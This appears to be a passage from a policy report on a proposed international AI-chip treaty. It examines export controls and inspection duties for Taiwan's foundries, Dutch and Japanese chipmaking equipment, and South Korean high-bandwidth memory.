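In January 2025 the United States put Sophgo on its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not send controlled goods to without a licence. That month it also issued a rule for foundries and packaging companies. The rule's list of approved designers could serve as the start of a treaty register. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* connects the rule to the chips that reached Huawei.

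Foundries had relied mainly on warning signs, such as a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limit, and that customers could misstate performance in ways a foundry would struggle to detect. It therefore began presuming that advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips, and a foundry can overcome that presumption in three ways.

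The foundry can rely on the designer if the American government has approved the designer or it counts as "authorised". The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other friendly places, have no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves.

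The foundry can also package the chip itself outside those embargoed countries. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it must then attest, among other things, that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors or contains no high-bandwidth memory. Alternatively, one of 24 packaging companies on the original approved list can attest to the transistor count. The limit applies to the whole package, so splitting a processor into four dies of 10 billion transistors each would not avoid it.

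These tests suit a treaty because plants can apply them without relying on the customer's claims about speed. A foundry knows which process it is running and can learn the finished chip's transistor count from the packaging company.

The reports that foundries must file are less suitable. Each quarter, foundries tell the bureau how many controlled chips they sold to each authorised designer, and attach a form on the customer. The form covers such things as whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. Foundries do not have to report on *approved* designers, who include the four largest designers of AI chips. This exemption is sensible if the aim is to catch smugglers, but a treaty that limits the world's supply of AI chips would need to count Nvidia's chips first. Parties other than the United States would also want to receive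 the figures.

The rule is still changing. After 31 December 2026, a designer can count as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and then only for 180 days, according to the Federal Register. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power also made the packaging routes harder to use for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, according to BIS's notice *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that the location of the designer's ultimate parent matters, and that approved and authorised designers are unaffected.

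이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and that there is concern it will hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies. The change is well aimed, because a shell company in Singapore poses a risk similar to Sophgo's but its location draws less suspicion. As with designers and memory makers, a treaty's checks should apply equally to TSMC, Samsung and every packaging company.

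### Taiwan's own export controls

The rules described so far are American, and they reach TSMC because it uses American technology. A treaty duty would need to rest on Taiwanese law. Otherwise Taiwan's obligations would change whenever the United States amended its regulations.

Taiwan has some of the necessary powers. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, which describes the position in early 2025, finds that Taiwan can require licences for goods beyond the lists agreed in international export control groups, and can restrict named customers. Unlike most American partners, Taiwan also had some controls on advanced chips that covered all of China. Separate regulations limit how its citizens and companies can help China's chip industry.

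CSIS found that no American ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI or chip companies by name in the way the United States had, and that none had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods beyond US borders. Taiwan partly closed the first of these gaps in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers. Taiwanese exporters now need their government's permission to supply either company, but a list of names would still not have stopped Sophgo.

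Taiwan plans to address the second gap. In November 2026 its economics ministry was preparing to align its rules with the foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with the United States (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). The ministry wants to prevent Taiwan from becoming a route for chips and AI servers to restricted countries. It has another reason to hurry because BIS, in its November notice, threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls.

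Aligning with American export rules would give Taiwan legal tools that a treaty could use, but it would not create a duty to other states. If the United States permitted a sale, a Taiwanese rule that only mirrored the American one would permit it too. Taiwan's legislature would do better to refer to the treaty's register and thresholds in its law, and to let the ministry refuse an export that Washington had allowed.

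### Why Taiwan probably cannot sign

The government in Taipei, officially the government of the Republic of China, lost China's seat at the United Nations to the People's Republic in 1971. About a dozen states recognise the Taipei government. Beijing regards Taiwan as a province of China and opposes letting it join anything as a state. If the UN Secretary-General kept the treaty's official records, as is common, he would follow the General Assembly's practice and refuse a signature from Taipei.

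Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan adhere without signing, by declaring itself bound by the agreement's principles and accepting both routine inspections and challenge inspections, which follow up a suspicion. This is sensible, but it clashes with other parts of their draft, with results they cannot have intended. Read literally, the draft's presumption against sales to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State" would cut TSMC off from ASML. Beijing could reply that TSMC is inside a party, China, and that a Dutch machine bound for Taiwan is therefore a delivery to China.

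The World Trade Organization (WTO) solved a similar problem with a definition. Under its founding agreement, any "separate customs territory" that runs its own external trade can join, and an explanatory note defines "country" to include such territories. Taiwan joined in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. An AI treaty could likewise define "Party" in its articles on chips and machines to include a separate customs territory that has accepted inspection.

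### Three precedents

The draft's model is Taiwan's arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Republic of China ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but most states today do not count Taiwan as a party. Inspections in Taiwan rest on an agreement with the agency and the United States that took effect in December 1971, a few days before the agency recognised Beijing as China's only representative. The agency continued inspecting after that. It treats its dealings with Taiwan as non-governmental and calls it "Taiwan, China" in its reports.

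Inspectors have had access under this arrangement for over half a century. They can visit nuclear sites, count material and leave instruments in place. The agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Similar equipment could monitor a chip plant's loading dock.

The arrangement has also had a serious failure, when Taiwan secretly worked on nuclear weapons while under inspection. Inspectors noticed irregularities in the 1970s, but the work went on until January 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence. Washington then made Taiwan close the research reactor at the centre of the programme. The agency could not have forced the closure itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of international security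 agreements, explains that the agency can only report a violation to its board, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

The United States was a good guarantor in the nuclear case because it did not want Taiwan to have a bomb. The main weakness of applying that model to AI chips is that the United States wants Taiwan to make them, mostly for American companies. If TSMC secretly made an extra 100,000 chips, the most likely customer would be American, and China would have little reason to trust the United States to report it. The three-way agreement could still provide the legal basis for inspections, but the inspectors should send their findings to every party at the same time.

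Fisheries bodies offer more equal terms. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages tuna stocks, lets a "fishing entity" accept its rules by depositing a written undertaking with New Zealand, which keeps the convention's records. Taiwan did so in 2004 under the name Chinese Taipei. It takes part in decisions alongside China, and either party to a dispute involving Taiwan can send it to binding arbitration. The commission's members can also board one another's fishing vessels on the high seas, but a state must notify the commission before these procedures apply between it and a fishing entity.

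| Precedent | Taiwan's standing | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA and the United States | Bound by a three-way agreement, with no seat or vote | Enter nuclear sites, count material, install cameras and seals |
| WTO | Full member as a customs territory | Nothing, because the WTO has no inspectors |
| Pacific tuna commission | Takes part in decisions as a fishing entity | Board vessels on the high seas, under conditions |

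Only the nuclear arrangement puts foreign inspectors inside plants on Taiwanese soil, so it should supply the rules on access. The WTO offers useful wording on trade and a way to settle disputes. In 2016, for example, Taiwan won most of a case against Canada over import duties on steel pipe. The fisheries commission shows that Taiwan can have a say in a body that China also belongs to. But the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council invite additional *parties* to its discussions, so if Taiwan adhered without signing, it could not attend a meeting about its own factories.

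A treaty could combine the three by defining a "chip-producing entity" as a territory that controls its own chip exports and undertakes in writing to accept inspection. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), Taiwan supports Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on chip supply chains, through a joint statement with the United States and is not a signatory. A joint statement is an even looser method and would be too weak for inspections, because inspectors need a legal right to enter a building.

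### Objections from Beijing and Taipei

Beijing would object first to anything that implied Taiwan was a state, such as its representative's title or a signature beside those of presidents. It has accepted the awkward names Taiwan uses at the WTO and the fisheries commission, so a similar name would probably satisfy it. But Beijing could later withdraw its acceptance. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 and has not been invited since, after its voters elected a government that Beijing disliked. An AI treaty should therefore establish Taiwan's standing in its text, so that it lasts as long as the treaty and doesn't depend on a yearly invitation.

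China could make the harder demand that inspections in Taiwan go through Beijing, arguing that its signature covers Taiwan too. Taipei could not accept this, and the United States is unlikely to want Chinese officials deciding who enters the plants that make Nvidia's chips. China might settle for a sentence stating that inspections do not affect any party's position on Taiwan's status. It also has a practical reason to compromise, because without inspectors in Taiwan it could not check how many chips its main rival was receiving.

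China would then want its own nationals among the inspectors. States under nuclear inspection can refuse individual inspectors, and Taiwan would surely use the same right to refuse Chinese citizens. TSMC's processes would be very valuable to SMIC, and Taiwanese law treats them as a matter of national security. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people under that law with taking secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. A foreign inspector who took notes could also break it, so Taiwan would have to pass a law protecting inspectors as long as they kept to agreed limits.

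China could gain a good deal of confidence without sending anyone into the plant. The inspectorate could bring two identical cameras for each loading dock. Chinese engineers would choose one at random and take it apart in their own laboratory, and inspectors from other states would install the other. If someone had tampered with one camera in each pair, the engineers would have an even chance of finding the fault each time, and about a one in a thousand chance of missing it in all ten of ten pairs. Tampering with a single pair would escape notice half the time, so each dock should have several cameras. China would also receive the same wafer, die and package totals as the other states, and could compare them with the number of chips declared in American data centres.

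Challenge inspections would remain difficult. In the MIRI draft, both the United States and China would have to approve them in the Executive Council, so the United States could block a search of a TSMC plant that China suspected of supplying a secret American project. China could also demand repeated searches to disrupt production or collect secrets. A fairer rule would let any party request a search of a chip plant and let the head of the inspectorate decide within a day or two, with a yearly limit on requests. Inspectors would then see only what they needed to settle the question, such as the carriers, the masks and the bin of rejected dies.

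## Duties for the Netherlands and Japan: chipmaking equipment

Inspectors who count wafers in Taiwan can check only existing plants. Building new ones requires equipment, and the Netherlands and Japan make some of the machines that are hardest to replace. But a chipmaker owns its machines and can keep using them after the supplier stops selling. An equipment duty would therefore have to cover both the sale of a machine and what is needed to keep it running.

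### What each refusal would do to a factory

If suppliers refused to sell new machines, a factory could not expand, but it could maintain its existing output. Suppliers can also raise the output of machines they have already sold, so a treaty would have to cover upgrades too. About 343 of ASML's immersion DUV machines are in China, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). An upgrade that let each of them print 1% more wafers an hour would add as much capacity as three or four new machines, and a 10% upgrade would add as much as 34. Since April 2025, Dutch exporters have needed a licence for any add-on that speeds up a controlled machine by at least 1%, under the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant.

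Spare parts and servicing (repair, calibration, training and remote advice) affect the machines a factory already has. A rough example with invented figures shows how much servicing could matter. Suppose a machine runs for an average of 30 days between failures and ASML's engineers take one day to fix it. It would be available 30 days out of every 31, or 97% of the time. If the factory's own staff took ten days, it would be available 30 days out of every 40, or 75% of the time. Suppose also that each quarter 5% of the working machines developed a fault that nobody at the factory could repair. After a year 81% of the machines would still be usable, and after three years 54%. If lithography limited the factory's output, losing ASML's servicing would soon reduce output from 97% of the maximum to 75%, then to 61% after a year and 41% after three. The factory could slow the decline by stripping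 broken machines for parts.

People disagree about how well Chinese factories would cope without foreign servicing. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that experts expect China to struggle to keep its lithography machines running. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that other technicians could take over, and that a cut-off would push China into building its own maintenance industry and permanently end ASML's influence. Fouquet has a business to protect, and CNAS supports an American bill that would end the servicing. Both may be right, because output could drop at first and then recover as local engineers learned the work. CNAS adds that Chinese engineers already learn from foreign servicing, so continuing it would also help China build expertise.

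The engineers are also useful to a treaty because someone who visits a machine every month knows where it is and roughly how heavily it is used. ASML and its competitors should keep servicing machines that inspectors have seen and refuse to service undeclared ones. Owners would then have a reason to declare their machines, and would risk losing service if they moved them.

Withholding computational lithography software would have a narrower effect. Chipmakers use it to predict how light will distort a pattern, then alter the mask to compensate. A factory that lost the software could keep printing its current chips with its existing masks, but would find it harder to prepare masks for new chips.

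### A register of installed machines

In 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). With a register of installed machines, inspectors could have settled the matter in days. ASML would have listed every EUV machine it had delivered, and inspectors could have visited any whose location was in doubt.

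This register would be far shorter than one for chips. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips but only a few hundred EUV machines, each about the size of a bus. Immersion machines are more numerous, but inspectors could still record each one. Each entry should give the serial number, owner, building and condition of the machine, and the owner should give notice before moving, selling or dismantling it. The register should list the light source and optics separately, because someone could otherwise assemble an unlisted machine from the parts of several listed ones.

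Export licences are not enough on their own. The first Dutch rule on these machines, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), defines export as taking goods out of the European Union's customs territory, so ASML needs no export licence to deliver a machine to a plant in Germany or Ireland. A machine can also outlast the factory that bought it. The MIRI draft ends monitoring of a plant once it has closed under supervision, so the register would have to continue to cover the plant's machines after that.

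### Why the MIRI draft treats machines more strictly than chips

The MIRI draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties but not for sales of equipment, because a state could import machines, withdraw, and then make chips outside the treaty. In the invented order used to illustrate a count at TSMC, 10,000 wafers became about 208,000 chips. A plant that started that many wafers every month would make 2.5 million chips a year. A party that left the treaty after importing 100,000 chips would have only those chips, which would age quickly. With the machines for such a plant, it could make another 100,000 every two or three weeks.

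But the rule has a large gap, because Scher and colleagues leave parties free to sell one another equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips. The same EUV machine prints both, so a buyer could honestly order one for phone chips and decide a year later to make AI chips with it. Drafters should classify a machine by what it can print, whatever the buyer says it is for.

That would put almost every advanced machine under an American and a Chinese veto. China could delay TSMC's plants in Arizona, and the United States could delay SMIC's in Shanghai, for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. A fairer rule would presume approval for replacement machines and require consent only for added capacity. Capacity should be measured in wafers per hour. If ten old machines print 200 wafers an hour each and a new model prints 260, seven new machines provide slightly less than the old capacity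 and eight provide slightly more. The owner would destroy the old machines in front of inspectors. The draft does not mention spare parts, but the same principle could apply to them, with approval presumed for as many as the registered machines normally use.

### What only the Netherlands or only Japan can supply

Japan once led the world in lithography, but it makes no EUV machines, partly for political reasons. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a 2026 study by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how American and European research groups joined forces on EUV in 1999. Tensions between the United States and Japan kept out the two Japanese makers, Nikon and Canon. ASML joined, received a licence to make EUV machines, and bought the leading American lithography company in 2001. It now makes around 70 EUV machines a year. Canon has worked on a different method, which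 stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too quickly for leading-edge production. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, China had an EUV prototype by December 2025, but the machine was not yet commercially viable.

ASML dominates the market for immersion DUV machines, and Nikon is its only established competitor. A Dutch refusal to sell these machines therefore works fully only if Japan makes Nikon refuse too, although Nikon would need years to expand enough to replace ASML.

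Japan has its own near-monopolies, most of them less well known:

- Tokyo Electron makes practically all the machines that coat and develop wafers alongside EUV scanners.
- Lasertec was, as of 2025, the only company selling machines that inspect patterned EUV masks with EUV light. Other inspection methods exist but can miss some defects.
- Hoya and AGC make nearly all the blank plates for EUV masks.
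- JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo together dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, as ORF Middle East notes.
- Ajinomoto, a food company, makes nearly all the insulating film inside the boards that carry large processors.

Much of Japan's other equipment has competitors, including American tools for etching and for depositing thin layers. Some Japanese chemicals are probably replaceable too. In September 2026 China imposed measures that will limit Japan's sales of a key chipmaking chemical, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026), and a government is unlikely to restrict its own factories' purchases of something they cannot get elsewhere.

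Photoresist gives Japan a kind of power that the Netherlands lacks. A machine lasts for many years, but photoresist typically keeps for about a year or less, so a factory cannot stockpile much of it. The one-year version of the earlier Shapley calculation left out both states because installed machines would keep running. If a halt in photoresist supply stopped production within months, Japan would belong in that calculation. South Korea's share would then be 0.8/4, or 20%, and Taiwan, the United States and Japan would each have 0.2/3 + 0.8/4, or 26.7%.

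Japan should hesitate to halt photoresist exports, because that would stop production of phone chips along with AI chips. Tracking photoresist shipments is more useful as a way to check how many wafers a plant makes. Suppose each EUV layer takes 2 millilitres and each wafer has 20 such layers. A plant that declares 10,000 wafers a month needs 400 litres. If Japanese suppliers reported sending it 500 litres a month, the extra 100 litres would be enough for 2,500 undeclared wafers, and inspectors could ask the plant to account for the difference.

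### Dutch and Japanese export controls

Both states already license exports of this equipment. The Dutch definition of a controlled immersion machine has two parts. The first is the smallest feature the machine can print, which the rule calculates as

0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

and limits to 45 nanometres or less. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. An immersion machine puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With light of 193 nanometres the result is 35.7 nanometres, so the rule covers it. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 comes to 51.9 and escapes.

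The second part is overlay, the precision with which a machine aligns a new pattern with the one beneath it. A factory without EUV can still make advanced chips by printing a single layer in several passes, but a small misalignment between passes ruins the die. The first Dutch rule set the limit at 1.50 nanometres. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended it to 2.40 nanometres, which brought older and less precise machines under the rule.

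Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list. According to Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023), they cover cleaning, deposition, annealing (heating the wafer), lithography, etching and testing. The rules define the equipment by the technology it uses or by its performance, as shown in CSIS's translation, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES cites reports that most of the items are used for processes of 10 to 14 nanometres and below.

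| In force | State | New licence requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, mostly for 10–14 nm processes and below |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Immersion machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Immersion machines with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Tools that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, speed upgrades, mask software |
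| 28 May 2025 | Japan | Further items, including some silicon and germanium compounds |
| 14 February 2026 | Japan | A further revision for critical and emerging technologies |

The last two rows are based on documents from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). *「外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令」が閣議決定されました* (2025) lists the compounds, and *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) gives the date. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) announced the 2026 revision.

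In November 2025 the more precise immersion machines moved from the Dutch list to the European Union's, which binds every member state. The 1.50–2.40 tier stayed on the national list, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The national rule covers only exports from the Netherlands, so a German dealer's sale of a used machine in that tier to China would depend on German law.

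Dutch licensing would be a good base for a treaty. Applicants must name the final destination and the end user, and customs can ask for the sales contract. The government can withdraw a licence if the information was false, if the exporter broke the licence conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy. It expected only 24 applications at first and 20 a year after that, few enough for an international body to read them all. The official explanation calls the requirement proportionate partly because of the country's exceptional position in the supply chain, and a treaty could use the same argument from capacity.

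Japan's rules departed further from its own past practice. Japan had previously restricted only items on international control lists, according to *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*. The new rules do not single out any country, but exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*. Japan did not plan to apply a presumption of denial to applications for other destinations. Requiring licences achieves little if the state grants them all, so a treaty would have to specify whether the ministry should grant or refuse them.

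Servicing is the main gap in the law. CSIS found in early 2025 that American allies controlled services only when they might support weapons of mass destruction, and did not put chipmaking in that category. The Dutch rules cover specially designed parts, software, and the technology needed to use a controlled machine, but a Dutch engineer who repairs an old machine without supplying any of these may not need a licence. The Dutch and Japanese parliaments would probably have to pass new laws before their governments could promise to control servicing.

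Delayed enforcement has also weakened the controls. The two governments announced their plans in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September. Chinese customs data cited by CSIS show that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan. When the Dutch government extended its rule in 2024, the change took effect the day after publication. Treaty limits should likewise count machines delivered after the talks become public, or buyers will stock up before ratification.

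### The US–Dutch negotiations of 2022–2024

The Netherlands can stop anyone from acquiring new EUV machines, so one might expect it to bargain well. Dylan tested this expectation by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials who took part in the talks on immersion machines, coding some of their answers, and comparing them with the record of rules and sales.

In October 2022 the United States put controls on 11 types of American equipment and urged its allies to follow. In January 2023 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, concluded an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit sales of immersion machines to China. The Dutch rule followed in June, but the government then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%.

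The United States objected, and the Dutch government withdrew licences for two of the most advanced immersion models in January 2024. The United States had already gone further in October 2023, when it claimed authority over machines in the 1.50–2.40 tier bound for advanced Chinese plants if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government added the same tier to its own control list in September 2024, which returned the licensing of those machines to it.

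Dylan concludes that ASML gave the Netherlands little leverage on its own, although some of this looks like leverage. American officials called their own 2022 controls a "down payment" to win Dutch support, but the United States would have imposed them only if it expected them to work against China. ASML also gained a profitable year, on a timetable the two governments had agreed in advance. American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule from the outset, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly out of respect for the alliance, and none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

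These interviews are limited evidence. Dylan's post previews a longer paper and does not give the number of interviewees. Former American officials may prefer to remember having more leverage, while Dutch officials may prefer to say they were forced, since that shifts China's anger to Washington. Some of the Americans also spoke after the surge in sales had embarrassed them. If nobody feared retaliation, that may be because the Dutch were cooperating at the time. The finding that the Dutch would not have acted so soon without American pressure is more reliable, because ASML's sales gave them an obvious reason to wait.

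The case also tested only whether the Netherlands could keep selling when the United States wanted it to stop, and it could not. A treaty might instead require the Netherlands to refuse a machine the United States wants, perhaps for an American plant that has reached its agreed capacity. The United States could then apply the same pressure, and the Netherlands' 21% share under the Shapley value does not indicate whether the Dutch government could withstand it. A treaty should let the Dutch government cite a decision by the other parties when it refuses, so that it does not face the United States alone.

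The Dutch have since opposed American pressure more openly. In November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, the pending American bill on equipment sales and servicing (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He said the bill could prevent ASML from doing any business in China. If a treaty required ASML to give up the same business, the Netherlands would have a claim to compensation for the lost revenue.

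### Parts from Germany and the United States

An EUV machine has important American parts as well as German mirrors and lasers. Only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build the light source, which has more than 450,000 components and uses Trumpf's lasers. ASML also has a large research site in Connecticut, and its tools for finding defects at EUV scale come from California.

Germany's duty could be fairly light while its companies sell these parts only to ASML, because a Dutch licence then covers the finished machine. Germany would mainly have to stop Zeiss and Trumpf from supplying anyone trying to build a competing machine, or from directly repairing an undeclared one. It should also report deliveries to ASML. If Trumpf delivered 80 lasers in a year and ASML completed 70 machines, the other ten lasers should be in a warehouse or in use as spares. The report would need its own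 legal basis, since a delivery from Germany to the Netherlands is not an export under European law.

The United States needs a different duty, because it already uses the American parts in Dutch machines to claim authority over them. It should keep supplying light sources for every machine the treaty allows, and give up the right to block sales of those machines under its own export rules. Otherwise the Netherlands could approve a machine for South Korea, with every other party's agreement, and still be unable to ship it because of a trade dispute with Washington. American officials will not like this, but they would keep whatever say the treaty gave them over such sales.

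### Whether the two states should have identical duties

As with memory makers and foundries, the rules should be identical wherever companies in both countries make the same thing. ASML and Nikon should have the same overlay limit, start date and policy on refusals. DIGITIMES expected Japan's 2023 controls to hurt Japanese suppliers more than their American and Dutch competitors, because the Japanese companies had larger market shares in China. That is a reason to compensate Japan rather than give Nikon a looser limit.

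Some duties would still fall on one state alone. Only the Netherlands can keep the EUV register, which matters most for restraining the industry over a decade. Only Japan can report on most of the world's photoresist, and its chemical companies would be more useful than ASML in an emergency. But the treaty should assign both duties by role rather than by country, so that they would also apply to a new producer.

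Japan should also be responsible for the foreign plants its companies own. In 2019 it began to require individual licences for several chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, including hydrogen fluoride. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal, but it made the controls much less effective. A treaty that covered only shipments from Japan would invite the same response.

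## Duties for South Korea: high-bandwidth memory

South Korea's main duty would be to account for every stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) its companies make. Korean chipmakers produce most of the world's HBM, and nearly all HBM goes into AI chips. Each stack ends up in a single chip package, where inspectors can count it again.

### How HBM is made and why AI chips need it

An HBM maker prints memory circuits on wafers, much as for ordinary DRAM. It then etches thousands of narrow holes through each die, fills them with copper to carry signals vertically, and grinds the die thinner than a human hair. It bonds 8, 12 or 16 of these dies on top of a base die. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of surviving, only about 89% of stacks will work, so an honest maker will always have rejects to account for.

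Stacking makes room for far more connections. An ordinary memory module sends data over 64 wires at once. A stack of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's B300, has 1,024, and each carries about 8 billion bits a second, which comes to roughly 1,000 gigabytes a second. The B300 has eight stacks of 12 dies each:

- Capacity: 8 stacks × 12 dies × 3 GB = 288 GB
- Bandwidth: 8 stacks × 1,000 GB/s = 8,000 GB/s

A processor needs this speed because it has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters of one byte each and uses all of them for every token (a word or part of a word). To generate one token for one user, a B300 has to read 200 gigabytes, which takes 25 milliseconds, so it can generate at most 40 tokens a second for that user. The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond,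 so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time. With ordinary desktop memory, at about 100 gigabytes a second, each token would take two seconds.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users with each read. Training also reuses each parameter many times once the chip has fetched it, so bandwidth usually limits running a model more than training one.

### The American control of December 2024

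The United States began controlling HBM with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau wanted to slow production of Chinese AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. The rule covers memory stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area.

A stack in the B300 takes up about 120 square millimetres, so it scores about 8.3. HBM2, a much older type, delivers 256 gigabytes a second from 92 square millimetres and still scores 2.8. According to the bureau, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. A designer could easily have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more stacks that were smaller and slower, but halving both the area and the bandwidth of a stack leaves its score unchanged.

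The control applies to South Korea through the foreign direct product rule, because Korean memory plants use American tools and software. SK hynix needs an American licence to sell a stack made in Icheon to a customer in Shanghai, even though the stack never enters the United States. The bureau presumes denial if the customer or its parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. It presumes approval for other companies' plants in those places. A Chinese company cannot avoid the control by taking delivery in Singapore, because the seller still needs a licence if it knows the company is headquartered in China.

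The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. That probably explains why Samsung shipped so many stacks to Chinese customers that month.

The HBM control does not cover stacks packaged with a processor, provided that processing is the package's main function. The finished chip may fall under the controls on AI chips instead, or under neither set of controls if it is weak enough. The HBM control still covers a stack attached only to its own base die. The exclusion avoids controlling the same memory twice, but it creates a loophole. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that companies outside China had packaged Samsung's stacks with cheap processors, using solder weak enough for Chinese buyers to remove the memory.

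A treaty could catch such packages by comparing their memory bandwidth with their processing power. Nvidia's H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance of about 15,800, or 0.3 gigabytes a second per point. A processor that scored 100 and carried four older stacks of 460 gigabytes a second each would have 18 per point, sixty times as much. Some networking chips need a lot of memory but little processing power, so officials should ask about a high ratio before refusing a package because of it.

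### Changes since 2024

American rules still ban shipments of loose memory stacks to China, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, but smugglers evade them. *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026) reports that Korean-made stacks sell in China for about $4,000 each.

US policy on finished chips loosened in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began case-by-case review of exports to China of chips with a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a processing performance below 21,000. The H200 qualifies and the B300 does not. Each H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a licence for 100,000 chips would allow 600,000 stacks to go to Chinese companies that could not legally buy the stacks separately. There is some reason to treat the two cases differently, because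 memory bonded to an H200 is hard to reuse in a Huawei chip. A treaty's accounts would still have to include those stacks.

Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power left HBM out of its new data-centre control. The rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which is the basis for American authority over Korean HBM stacks. The 2024 rule also gave manufacturers time to adjust through a temporary licence for some HBM sent to plants in China, mainly for products that companies from other countries will use outside China. It set that licence to expire on 31 December 2026.

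### South Korea's own law

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires permits for exports of strategic goods, most of which are on lists agreed in international export control groups. According to CSIS, South Korea, like Taiwan, can add other goods on its own authority. The government could therefore probably require permits for HBM exports without a new statute. Its powers to restrict named customers are narrower than those of the United States. If a buyer in Malaysia resold Korean HBM to China, Korean law might not cover the resale.

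South Korea protects its know-how more strictly. It has often used its Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology to stop companies transferring technology to mainland China, even where there was no link to weapons, according to an industry report quoted by CSIS. The Act can protect Samsung's method of bonding dies, but it does not replace a licence on the stacks themselves. It might also apply to a foreign inspector's notes, so South Korea, like Taiwan, would need to protect inspectors who kept to agreed limits.

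CSIS suggests that South Korea might gain an exemption from the American controls by adopting equivalent ones. But the bureau describes the 2024 rule's exemption for states with equivalent controls as covering chipmaking equipment, so South Korea would probably have to negotiate a separate exemption for memory. That would be worth doing because a duty based on Korean law, like one based on Taiwanese law, would remain in force if the American rules changed.

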